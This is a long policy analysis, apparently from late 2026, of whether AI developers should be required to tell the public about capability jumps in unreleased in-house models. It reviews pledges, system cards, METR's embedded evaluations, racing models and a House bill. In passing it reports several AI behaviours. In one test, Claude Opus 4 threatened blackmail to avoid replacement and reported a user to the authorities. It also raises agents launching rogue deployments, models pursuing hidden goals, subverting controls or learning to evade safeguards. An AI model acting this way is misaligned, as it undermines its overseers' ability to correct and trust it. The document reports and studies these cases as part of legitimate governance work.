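| Promised to the public | Reports on capabilities, limits, uses and safety tests | A safety framework and an account of how the company follows it | Nothing |
| Trigger for publishing | Public release of a significant new model | No release needed | None |
| May withhold | Safety results that would be irresponsible to publish | Information that increases risk or is too commercially sensitive | Everything |
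| Others who receive information | Other companies and governments | Trusted bodies such as home governments | Auditors and a board committee |

The accord does have one advantage for unreleased models, which is that it covers training as well as deployment. A company that takes it seriously will therefore look for dangerous abilities long before a release, and an outside auditor may then know about them too.

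In the research case, the 2023 pledge would at most lead the company to tell other developers and the government about its model. Under the accord, the board and the auditors might learn of it, although the accord lists only cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as areas to monitor. The encryption case fits the accord better because breaking encryption is a cybersecurity ability, but only the board and the auditors would have to know. None of the pledges covers what a model might experience, so in the sentience case the company could keep all of them and publish nothing about its tests.

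### How well companies kept the 2023 pledge

Wang and colleagues split the 2023 commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its model's limitations. They scored all 16 companies on each, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every item and agreed about 76 percent of the time. Vague wording in the commitments caused many of the disagreements.

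The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Anthropic second with 80, while Apple, the last company to sign, scored 13.

The average for public reporting was 64 percent. All 16 companies described what their models could do, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) reported safety evaluations. Wang and colleagues note that the market rewards companies for describing capabilities. Publicizing a model's skill in mathematics, for example, advertises the product. There is much less reason to publicize the skills of a model that isn't for sale, and telling rivals about them could put the developer at a disadvantage.

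A score of zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company could have kept a promise without showing it. That could explain a zero on a promise about security, but not on a promise to publish. A more serious limit for judging public notice is that the study looked at one flagship model per company, so it couldn't show whether companies reported on every significant release, or how promptly.

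Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after signing such a pledge, explaining what they did about each promise. Anthropic already had a web page that tracked its own commitments. The 2026 accord does not require such a report, so a future study of this kind might have little to score.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led by Stanford researchers, measures disclosure more broadly, giving developers up to 100 points for disclosing how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. In the 2025 edition, the average score fell to about 40 from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The drop is somewhat hard to interpret because the researchers changed some of the questions and added companies, but it still suggests that developers hadn't become steadily more open as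 their models improved.

### Late and missing system cards

Developers mainly keep the 2023 reporting promise through system cards, which some companies call model cards. In 2025, three major developers released important models without one.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to users in March 2025 but didn't publish its model card until weeks later. Google said that the first release was experimental, that it had tested the model's safety, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* objected that for weeks outsiders couldn't tell whether Google had done any safety testing or whether the model had dangerous abilities. It is harder to say whether Google broke its promise, because the 2023 pledge arguably set no deadline for the reports.

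In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. OpenAI said the model didn't require one because it was not a "frontier" model, according to Today Headline's *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*. The 2023 wording partly supports OpenAI, since the version it signed covered only models that went beyond the industry's best. But that wording also left OpenAI to decide whether its own model was important enough to report on.

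xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card about six weeks later. In the meantime an adviser to the company said that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI had not published the results. It doesn't appear to have explained the delay. xAI had never signed the 2023 pledge, and the Seoul pledge doesn't mention system cards, so it may not have broken any specific promise.

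California's law would now settle some of these arguments. Its deadline for the report has no exception for experimental releases, and whether a model counts as "frontier" doesn't depend on the developer's opinion. It's unclear whether the law would have covered GPT-4.1, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much computing power it used to train the model.

Companies can also change their promises. In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of risk by the time a model reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not fully kept this promise when it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections in May 2025. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that it had revised the system in October 2024, and that its current policy set capability thresholds for the fourth level.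 The current policy did set those thresholds, but the original promise had also covered specific tests for early warning signs. The main list of revisions on Anthropic's website omitted the change, but a marked-up copy of the policy linked from the same page showed it.

A company may change its policy in good faith. Companies that wrote their rules in 2023 were guessing about models that didn't exist yet, and some of the guesses were bound to be wrong. But outsiders have to compare the old and new versions line by line to find out what a company no longer promises. SB 53's rule on explaining material changes should make it easier to spot promises dropped from a framework.

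### Outside assessors with inside access

The developer chooses what to include in a system card. During 2026, several developers also let outside groups study unreleased models and internal records. The best known of these groups is the nonprofit METR.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes one of the first large efforts, its Frontier Risk Report. METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information such as how the companies used them. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any human knowing. The Frontier Risk Report gave the public notice of a worrying finding about in-house models without requiring a release or an incident first.

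METR has also criticized Anthropic, which cooperated with it. METR (2026) found that a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed people about their use of its model. METR thought the answers were weak evidence about the overall risk because of the small sample, the survey's framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

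In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for evaluators who would work inside AI companies and publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI expressed similar support days later. But as late as October 5, both companies were negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies worried that trade secrets would leak, or that evaluators would take them to a rival. Anthropic said this account didn't describe all its talks, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

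CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms with METR that Anthropic announced on October 15. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can demand narrow redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted text.

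Most of Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. The company plans three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. If an evaluator in the lowest tier discovered a capability jump, Anthropic could legally stop it from telling anyone.

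OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, on November 16. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because the finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

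One term that could greatly affect public notice bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a new model had automated half of the team's work, Apollo would have to find other evidence or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report only the refusal and how it limited the conclusions.

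thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of what OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged in September, which was access like an employee's. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of keeping its word under the White House Accord. On that narrower measure it has done more than it promised, because the accord doesn't require an assessor to publish anything.

Evaluators' financial ties to developers are another concern. Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that already runs a joint business group with it. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. METR avoids the most obvious conflict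 by refusing payment from AI companies, though it accepts access to their models and free use of them. It still depends on companies being willing to give it access again.

### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, is the closest thing so far to public notice in the research case. Anthropic had invited METR to work out how much AI was speeding up its own development. No law required the study or its publication.

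METR spent about 11 weeks on the assessment. It had internal test scores for unreleased models, data on training and efficiency, staff surveys, and around 15 interviews with key employees, according to passages thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very unsure of this estimate and wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

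The main measurement behind this is a combined score on many tests, which since October 2025 had grown at an estimated 1.9 times its earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration, and attributed most of it to Anthropic's use of AI in research. People were still in charge of that research, and METR learned that AI mostly assisted them, though there were signs that it would soon contribute more on its own.

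The assessment also disclosed unreleased models, which METR called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* recounts METR's report that Anthropic had finished training them between July and October. In informal polls, staff who used the most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That figure is doubtful because overall progress had only doubled, and METR found such self-reports hard to interpret. The public still learned more about the models behind the speed-up from METR than from Anthropic's prospectus.

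The unreleased models affected the result. thezvi explains that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic made one big jump, with its Mythos model, and otherwise kept to its old pace. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend. A reporting law that covers only released models could therefore give the public a wrong idea of how fast AI is improving, even if every company obeyed it.

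METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The agreement allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that there were redactions, say whether the findings depended on them, and publish its overall conclusions about risk.

The redactions matter most for METR's forecast. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress from continuing over the following 12 months, which is perhaps its most alarming finding. But Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check this conclusion. METR said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information, and acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal.

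Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, explained the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing exactly what drove the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

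The safety reason is a serious one, because if AI research is moving dangerously fast, publishing a detailed guide to speeding it up could add to the danger. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic from its competitors, so outsiders can't tell how much each reason contributed. The safety reason is also weaker for some information. A statement that a certain bottleneck looks unlikely to limit progress would probably help a rival much less than a description of a training method, which could help a great deal.

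McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks. According to thezvi, the journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena the company for more. Congress has that power, but its members might read the full report without making it public.

### The case for leaving disclosure voluntary

METR's assessment supports the case for voluntary disclosure. To require the same information, a legislature would first have had to define research acceleration and choose how to measure it, and it might well have chosen badly. Anthropic and METR worked out a method during the study, and METR published the results about a week after the study ended.

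Companies can also use voluntary reports to cover topics that no lawmaker thought of. Wang and colleagues criticize how the 2023 pledge worked, but accept that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and pursue aims other than avoiding legal trouble. Anthropic's system cards include interviews with its models about their own welfare, which no statute mentions. When a report is mandatory and enforced by a fine, lawyers have a reason to include only what the statute lists.

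The weakness of this argument is that openness can hurt the company that practices it. In May 2025 Anthropic published a 120-page system card for Claude Opus 4. In one fictional test scenario, the model learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair, and it frequently threatened to expose him. In another test, it reported its user's wrongdoing to the authorities. Headlines focused on the blackmail, and people on social media attacked Anthropic over the model's readiness to inform on its users. Today Headline warned that other companies might respond by disclosing less. A rival whose model behaved the same way could have avoided this reaction by not running the tests or by leaving them out of its report.

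Anthropic's Michael Gerstenhaber had told the same writer that he hoped for the opposite, a "race to the top" in which one company's openness puts pressure on the rest. There is some evidence for this too. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach prompted Anthropic to search its own test logs, and Meta later disclosed an incident of its own. But that pressure followed an attack on an outside company, which had already disclosed it publicly. A company that quietly makes a discovery in its own laboratory faces no similar pressure.

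Voluntary disclosure also carries legal risk. California is suing OpenAI over the breach, and the FTC is investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic. The authorities have good reason to investigate, and they might have learned of some of the incidents anyway. But Anthropic searched its logs voluntarily, and another company's lawyers might now advise against such a search.

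## Arguments for and against a duty to notify the public

When disclosure is voluntary, the companies that tell the public the most also take most of the blame. A law requiring every developer to give notice would remove that disadvantage. Critics can reply that such a law would help criminals and rivals, or lead developers to test their models less.

### The argument for a duty

The main argument has four premises and a conclusion:

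1. Developers use their most capable models in-house before they release them.
2. Those models can affect people outside the company.
3. People can't respond to something they don't know about.
4. Developers have reasons to stay silent.
5. The law should therefore require developers to notify the public.

There is good evidence that AI companies use new models in-house before releasing or announcing them. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. They also cite an Anthropic employee who said that by May 2022 the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November. More recently, Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*.

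Stix and her co-authors, writing for Apollo Research, expect developers to keep some of their best systems in-house permanently, because a system that can do AI research could be worth more to its owner than the revenue from selling access to it. This was not yet the norm in late 2026, when the leading companies were still releasing strong models every few months. With a duty to notify, the public would therefore usually learn of a model weeks or months earlier. If a company never released a model, the notice might be the only way the public would learn of it.

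The premise that in-house models affect outsiders is true of only some of them. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. Kwon and Casper (2026) add in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that staff often use versions of a model that comply with any request, and that in-house use determines which products the public gets later, and how soon. Stix and colleagues worry about two larger dangers: a model that secretly pursues its own goals while doing the company's research, and a company that gains, unnoticed, enough power to threaten democratic government. These are forecasts, though serious ones. A model that only helps staff tidy up old code may affect nobody else, so the premise supports a duty limited to major capabilities.

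The sentience case needs a different premise, because the possible victim is the model. Supporters of a duty to notify would have to argue that the public has a legitimate interest in how a company treats something that may be able to suffer, as many people think the public has in how a laboratory treats monkeys.

People could respond to notice in both the encryption and research cases. Banks could replace their systems. Nobody can personally guard against faster AI research, but voters and legislators can decide what to do about it. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, make this point in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). The leading companies have all said that AI policy should be set democratically, and Ball and Kokotajlo answer that people can't deliberate about systems they have never heard of. Kwon and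 Casper explain that a released model leads to user complaints, academic studies and press coverage even if its developer says nothing, while a model in internal use leads to none.

The premise that companies will stay silent is only partly right. Stix and colleagues argue that a company has reason to hide its progress if it expects the first developer of very powerful AI to win the whole market. But companies also like to impress customers, investors and recruits, and Anthropic chose to announce Mythos Preview's abilities even though it did not put the model on general sale. The bigger problem is that companies disclose selectively. Most of the companies that signed the 2023 White House pledge, for example, described their models' abilities but not their safety evaluations. A duty to notify the public would matter most for facts that a company finds embarrassing or wants to keep from its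 rivals.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow without a fifth, that public notice would do more good than harm and would work better than telling only the government. Most of the disagreement is about this fifth premise.

### Two proposals

Ball and Kokotajlo had disagreed about SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, but they agreed on transparency. Under their main proposal, a developer would tell the public when it first observed that a model had reached a "novel and major capability", as measured by the developer's own safety plan. The developer would disclose that it had reached the capability but not how. A federal AI institute could make the announcement without naming the company.

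A capability jump would trigger this duty even without a release, an injury or a share sale, so the duty would cover a model that only staff can use. Legislatures wouldn't have to define each dangerous ability, because the developer's safety plan already does so. But the developer would then set its own trigger, a weakness that California's frameworks share. A company whose plan had no threshold for automated AI research could stay silent about a model that achieved it. A law could fix part of this by listing the abilities that every plan must cover.

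In the encryption case, the developer would probably have to announce an advanced hacking ability, but not that a particular kind of encryption was weak. In the sentience case, it would announce nothing, since safety plans deal with danger to people. The developer might not stay anonymous for long, because so few companies could be responsible. The two companies behind the cryptographic discoveries of December 2026 stayed anonymous for only three days.

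The other three measures are publishing the goals and principles that a company trains its models to follow, publishing a redacted version of its argument that a model is safe, and protecting whistleblowers. The safety argument would be published so that scientists and the public can look for mistakes, and no regulator would have to approve it.

Ball and Kokotajlo describe when to give notice, but only briefly describe what it should contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail. It covers any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use it too. It divides the information to disclose into four categories.

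| Category | What the developer would disclose | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How in-house models differ from released ones, scores on tests of AI research, and the share of internal computing that goes to in-house models | Outsiders can spot a capability jump and judge the pace of progress | Rivals learn about the company's research strategy and may speed up |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and how many of the changes to training systems a human expert reviews | Outsiders can judge how serious an internal accident might be | Rivals learn about the company's methods, and thin oversight looks bad |
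| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and other safeguards, and how the company has tested them | Experts can find weaknesses, and others get some assurance | Attackers, or the model itself, may learn how to get around the safeguards |
| Governance | Prohibited uses, who has access, and how the company handles warning signs | Outsiders can judge whether the company controls its models responsibly | The company may examine itself less closely, or point to a rival with weaker rules |

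Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by publishing general summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted evaluators. If a company can't answer everything, they would have it answer four questions first: how its in-house models differ from public ones, what safeguards it uses, which worrying behaviors it watches for and how it would respond to them, and how much of the work on its training systems a human expert checks.

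The question about how in-house models differ from public ones would contribute the most to public notice. An honest answer would reveal the research case and give at least some indication of the encryption case. None of the questions covers a model's welfare. The proposal is also closer to a list of what to disclose than to a legal duty, because for now it lets companies decide what to publish and what to report privately.

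Charnock and colleagues admit that outsiders would struggle to verify such reports, but they think companies have little incentive to mislead, because the reports would leave a written record that could later prove false. That seems a bit optimistic, since a record only deters lying if someone can eventually check it, and outsiders may never get to examine a model that the company doesn't release.

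### Attackers, rivals and racing

A public notice can help rivals and attackers. Ball and Kokotajlo propose disclosing that a breakthrough has happened while withholding the method. This works fairly well in the research case, because announcing that a model can do most of a company's research doesn't explain how to build one. But a rival that knows such a model is possible can invest in building one with more confidence. In the encryption case, naming the weak algorithm could help a well-funded attacker find the flaw. METR acknowledged in its 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that transparency sometimes conflicts with security.

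The conflict is much greater if companies publish methods. Kokotajlo's organization, the AI Futures Project, favors making nearly all research at the leading companies public, including algorithms, as part of a deal between the United States and China. Its *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* estimates very roughly that 67 percent of algorithmic progress would then leak to secret projects, compared with 14 percent if researchers stay locked inside secure data centers. Notice of a capability jump requires far less than either plan and should leak far less.

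Another argument against a duty to notify is that public notice could make companies race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which people chose between safe and unsafe development. Players' positions in the race and the earlier moves affected how often they chose the unsafe option, but their general willingness to take risks did not significantly predict it. Companies may behave differently from players in an experiment, but every other developer would learn from a public notice of a breakthrough that it had fallen behind.

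Information can also make a race less intense. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* uses a mathematical model to show that competitors who discover they are far apart may compete less, while those who discover they are close may cut corners on safety to win. So a public notice could reduce competition if it revealed that one company was years ahead, but could lead companies to neglect safety if it revealed that three were level.

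In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) give a reason to think that secrecy is worse when companies want to slow down together. In their model, two companies each choose a speed of development from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and safety research advances at a fixed speed between the two. Whenever the leading company's AI is ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits.

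Each company can see the other's progress only after a delay, L, because new models stay in-house for a while. Suppose both have been advancing only as fast as safety research, at a fraction g of full speed. If one secretly starts to race, it builds a lead of L × (1 − g) before the other can react. If g is 0.5, a six-month delay gives it a lead worth three months of full-speed progress, while a six-week delay reduces that lead to three weeks.

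Whether restraint can last also depends on the danger and on how progress affects profits. Suppose a year of full-speed progress raises a company's profits by about half (α = 0.4 in the model), and a year of its rival's progress cuts them by a little under a fifth (β = 0.2). If the danger is the same whenever AI is ahead of safety research, the two dividing lines are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. In this example they equal 0.1 and 0.2, which correspond to yearly risks of about 10 and 18 percent.

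| Yearly risk of disaster when AI is ahead of safety research | Can both companies keep holding back? |
|---|---|
| Below about 10% | No, however short the delay |
| About 10% to 18% | Only if each sees the other's progress soon enough |
| Above about 18% | Yes, whatever the delay |

The percentages come from invented profit figures, but the pattern is general. Earlier notice helps in the middle row, where the danger is large enough to make restraint attractive but too small to deter cheating. It doesn't guarantee restraint, because both companies racing is a stable outcome in every row.

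This is a good reply to the claim that notice always speeds up competition. It only partly supports telling the public, because the restraint works as long as the rival finds out. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing an outside evaluator in each company. The reply matters more if companies want to slow down, as Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in September 2026, with support from other chief executives. If they don't, one company's announcement that it has automated its research could well make the others hurry.

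### Vague triggers and repeated alarms

"Breakthrough" would be a poor word for a statute, since people disagree about what counts as one even years later. Several proposals use criteria that are easier to check.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and with what effects. The measures include how researchers spend their time, how a company divides its computing power, how much it spends on computing compared with staff, and how often AI systems subvert its controls. No single measure is reliable, so the paper suggests reading several together. For example, it would be a bad sign if a company let AI make more of its high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in the AI's work.

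Kwon and Casper compare two kinds of triggers for reporting. One kind depends on what a model does, such as work the company relies on. The other is mechanical, such as the total computing power the company has used to run the model. Mechanical triggers are easier to verify but may miss a dangerous model or catch a harmless one. Either kind could miss gradual change. In one example, a company assesses a model in January and adjusts it daily through February. By March the model may be much more capable, though no single adjustment seemed important enough to report.

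Vagueness alone doesn't make a duty to notify unworkable. Securities law has worked for decades with the imprecise term "material". Anthropic has proposed a transparency rule that would require a system card when a company deployed a new model or added a "substantial and new capability" to an existing one. The company argued in *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* that such requirements could help policymakers decide whether further regulation is necessary. Vagueness is a much stronger objection to a duty to report AI sentience, because experts don't agree on what to measure.

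Too many notices could also lead people to ignore them. California's Proposition 65 requires businesses to warn people about listed chemicals, and many post warnings just to avoid lawsuits, so Californians see them in parking garages and coffee shops. From 2002 to 2011, the federal government ran a color-coded terrorism alert system that never dropped to its two lowest levels. The government then switched to alerts that describe a particular threat and expire on a set date.

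AI notices would be much rarer than chemical warnings. If the six companies in the White House Accord each reported every quarter, there would be 24 reports a year, which journalists and researchers could manage. But a company afraid of fines might describe every small improvement as a possible breakthrough. A law could reduce this risk by separating routine reports, which mainly specialists would read, from a short notice reserved for a few named thresholds. It could also penalize companies for misleading exaggeration.

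### Discouraging tests, and reports on fixed dates

A duty to announce embarrassing test results gives developers a reason not to run the tests. Among supporters of openness, Charnock and colleagues warn that pressure to publish could discourage companies from examining their own practices too closely, and the AI Futures Project accepts that full transparency might deter research that makes companies look bad.

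Periodic reporting is the best way to keep developers from avoiding a duty to notify by not looking for breakthroughs. A law could require each large developer to run a fixed set of tests on its most capable in-house model every quarter and publish a summary whatever the results. Skipping a test would break the law, and a missing result would be easy to notice. California's quarterly summaries lack this feature.

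Under a quarterly reporting schedule, a company that made a discovery the day after filing a report could wait almost three months to disclose it. Charnock and colleagues would therefore require a report every 90 days or whenever the company's use of in-house models changed significantly, whichever came first. The second condition gives companies some reason to avoid testing, since a company that doesn't test may not notice a significant change. But it would gain little, because the next scheduled tests would probably reveal the change anyway.

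Someone would have to choose the tests and keep them up to date. Charnock and colleagues note that the strongest models may already score close to the maximum on two of the tests they recommend. Once a model gets nearly everything right, a further jump in its ability barely changes its score.

### Telling the public or only the government

Most of these arguments support telling someone outside the company, but not necessarily the public. Stix and colleagues recommend what they call targeted transparency, in which a company tells selected staff and relevant government agencies what its in-house systems can do. Chan and colleagues want governments to set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. Maheshwari and colleagues would send evidence about possible insider threats mainly to regulators, because a public list of weak points could help a disloyal employee.

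The case for telling only the government is strongest when secrecy protects people and officials can act on the information. In the encryption case, an agency could warn banks and software makers before criminals knew there was anything to look for. A regulator can also see raw test results that no company would publish.

One argument for telling the public is that the people who would otherwise share the secret may not be trustworthy. Ball and Kokotajlo warn that only AI companies and the top of the US government could know about world-changing systems, a situation they call "fundamentally inconsistent with our republican form of government". An agency might want to use a new capability itself or, as the AI Futures Project points out, depend for advice on experts from the companies it regulates. Outside scientists, courts and rival companies can't correct an official's mistake if they don't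 know what the official knows.

In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, a METR employee describes how secrecy hindered work on METR's Frontier Risk Report. The evaluators had to justify each question in advance by linking it to a specific risk, so they couldn't just ask a company to describe how it trained its models. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a small group within METR could discuss everything the companies had shared, and when the group could talk to others, they raised many points it had missed. The employee still expects a more limited system of outside audits, because full openness would require companies to give up extremely valuable secrets.

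There are several options in between:

- **Delayed notice** gives the government or affected companies time to act first. Google's security researchers, for example, normally give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. A deadline is essential, or the delay can become permanent.
- **Redacted notice** publishes the report without its most sensitive passages. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) did this with a statement that, except where the report noted otherwise, the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement is worth a lot if the evaluator writes it, and much less if the company does.
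- **Summary notice** discloses the general finding, such as "our best in-house model is much better at AI research than any model we sell". A summary is quick to publish but hard to check.
- **Anonymous or combined notice** leaves out which company is responsible. It protects trade secrets and may reduce racing, but the public can't hold any particular company to account.

The three test cases call for different choices. In the encryption case, the government should probably be told first, and the public warned by a fixed date without revealing the method. In the research case, a prompt public summary seems better, because the main question is political and a short statement gives attackers little help. In the sentience case, there is hardly any security reason for delay, and most of the people best able to judge the evidence are scientists and philosophers outside government. A redacted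 account of the tests would help them much more than a one-line announcement that the company had found "signs of sentience".

### Chemical and nuclear notice laws

US law already requires notice of some hazards. Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to report "abnormal occurrences", which are unscheduled events the commission considers significant for public health or safety.

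| Duty | Trigger | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical release | A listed substance escapes beyond the site in more than a set quantity | State and local emergency officials at once; the public can read the written follow-up |
| Chemical inventory | A site stores more than a set quantity of a hazardous chemical | State and local officials and the fire department every year; the public on request |
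| Toxics Release Inventory | A covered facility makes, processes or uses more than a set quantity of a listed chemical in a year | Everyone, through a public database |
| Abnormal occurrence | The NRC decides that an event meets its published criteria | The public within 15 days, as widely as reasonably possible; Congress in a yearly report |

The duty to report a chemical release resembles the AI incident laws because both apply only after something has gone wrong. The inventory duty is a more useful template for the three test cases. A company must list a tank of chlorine even if it has never leaked, and a similar rule might require a developer to list a powerful AI model that has never harmed anyone. The company can withhold a chemical's exact identity from its inventory as a trade secret if it can justify the claim, but it can't do so when it reports an emergency release.

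The analogy is weaker on measurement. A company must report an escape of 10 pounds of chlorine, and a pound is the same amount at every plant. Computing power is the nearest equivalent for AI, but it is only a rough guide to danger. A list of dangerous abilities with a test score for each would be a closer match, but nobody has agreed on one.

The act's inventory rules also exempt chemicals in research laboratories under expert supervision. A developer could argue that its in-house model deserves the same treatment. This argument is reasonable for a brief experiment, but less so for thousands of copies of a model that write most of the company's code, because they do the company's daily work, even if that work is research.

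The nuclear law handles this differently by having an agency decide whether the trigger has been met. The agency's criteria include numerical thresholds, such as an unintended radiation dose to an adult of 250 millisieverts or more, but also leave room for judgment. The law also requires the government to tell the public, which no federal statute does for a jump in AI capability. Like the chemical release rule, though, it covers events, so an unexpectedly powerful reactor design would not be an abnormal occurrence unless an incident occurred.

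Part of such a system already exists for AI. The NSA designates "covered frontier models", and Congress could require a public notice within 15 days of each decision. But the designation process is secret and voluntary. The NRC licenses every commercial reactor and, as Kwon and Casper point out, has inspectors on site, so it can usually find out about an event even if the operator would rather not report it. An AI agency without similar access would have to depend on developers to report events.

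## Bills that would create a duty, and the constitutional limits

In 2026 members of Congress introduced several bills that would go further than the state laws. One would make developers report some dangerous abilities to the government even if nothing had gone wrong. Another would make the largest developers publish outside assessments that cover models used only in-house. But none of the main bills would make a developer tell the public about a jump in capability as soon as it discovered one. A law that did so would have to survive a challenge under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak.

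### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced this bill (H.R. 9477) in June, and LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists no other sponsor. Despite the title, it covers more than incidents. Under the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a developer would have seven days to report any of seven kinds of "reportable activity" to the Commerce Department. Three of the seven are things a model is able to do:

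- materially help with cyberattacks on important software or infrastructure
- materially accelerate or automate AI research
- materially help people get or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons

In each case the ability must pose a potentially serious risk to national security or public safety. The other four kinds are attempts by a model to escape human control, theft of a model's weights, near misses that ended well only by luck, and anything similar that Commerce adds by regulation.

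This is the closest any of the main bills comes to making a jump in capability the trigger. The duty can apply even if the model isn't on sale and nobody has been hurt. It covers only models that Commerce has designated, but Commerce could base its thresholds on what a model can do, so a developer couldn't avoid the duty just by training a powerful model with less computing power.

The provision on AI research requires evidence that the model showed the ability "when unprompted". Staff who ask a model to design an experiment have prompted it. Read literally, the provision might therefore miss the most ordinary form of automated research and cover only a model that started the work by itself. The sponsor may have meant something narrower, such as excluding tests in which staff coach the model, but the bill doesn't define "unprompted".

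The reports would be secret, exempt from the Freedom of Information Act and from state and local records laws. If a report involves an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, Commerce must inform ten congressional leaders within 48 hours. The ten include the minority leaders of both chambers and the chairs of the relevant committees, but not the committees' ranking minority members. Moran's press release, carried by Capitol Releases, suggests that evidence of a self-improving model would always require notice within 48 hours, but under the bill's text the risk must also be imminent or ongoing.

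Developers would get some protection in return for secrecy. The government could not use a report to regulate the company that filed it or take enforcement action against it, except for breaking the reporting law itself. This sensibly addresses Wei and Heim's warning that people hide mistakes from agencies that may fine them. A developer that failed to report could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day.

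Commerce could still use the information to prevent harm and could probably issue a general warning, but the bill does not require it to warn anyone outside the government.

### The FRONTIER Act

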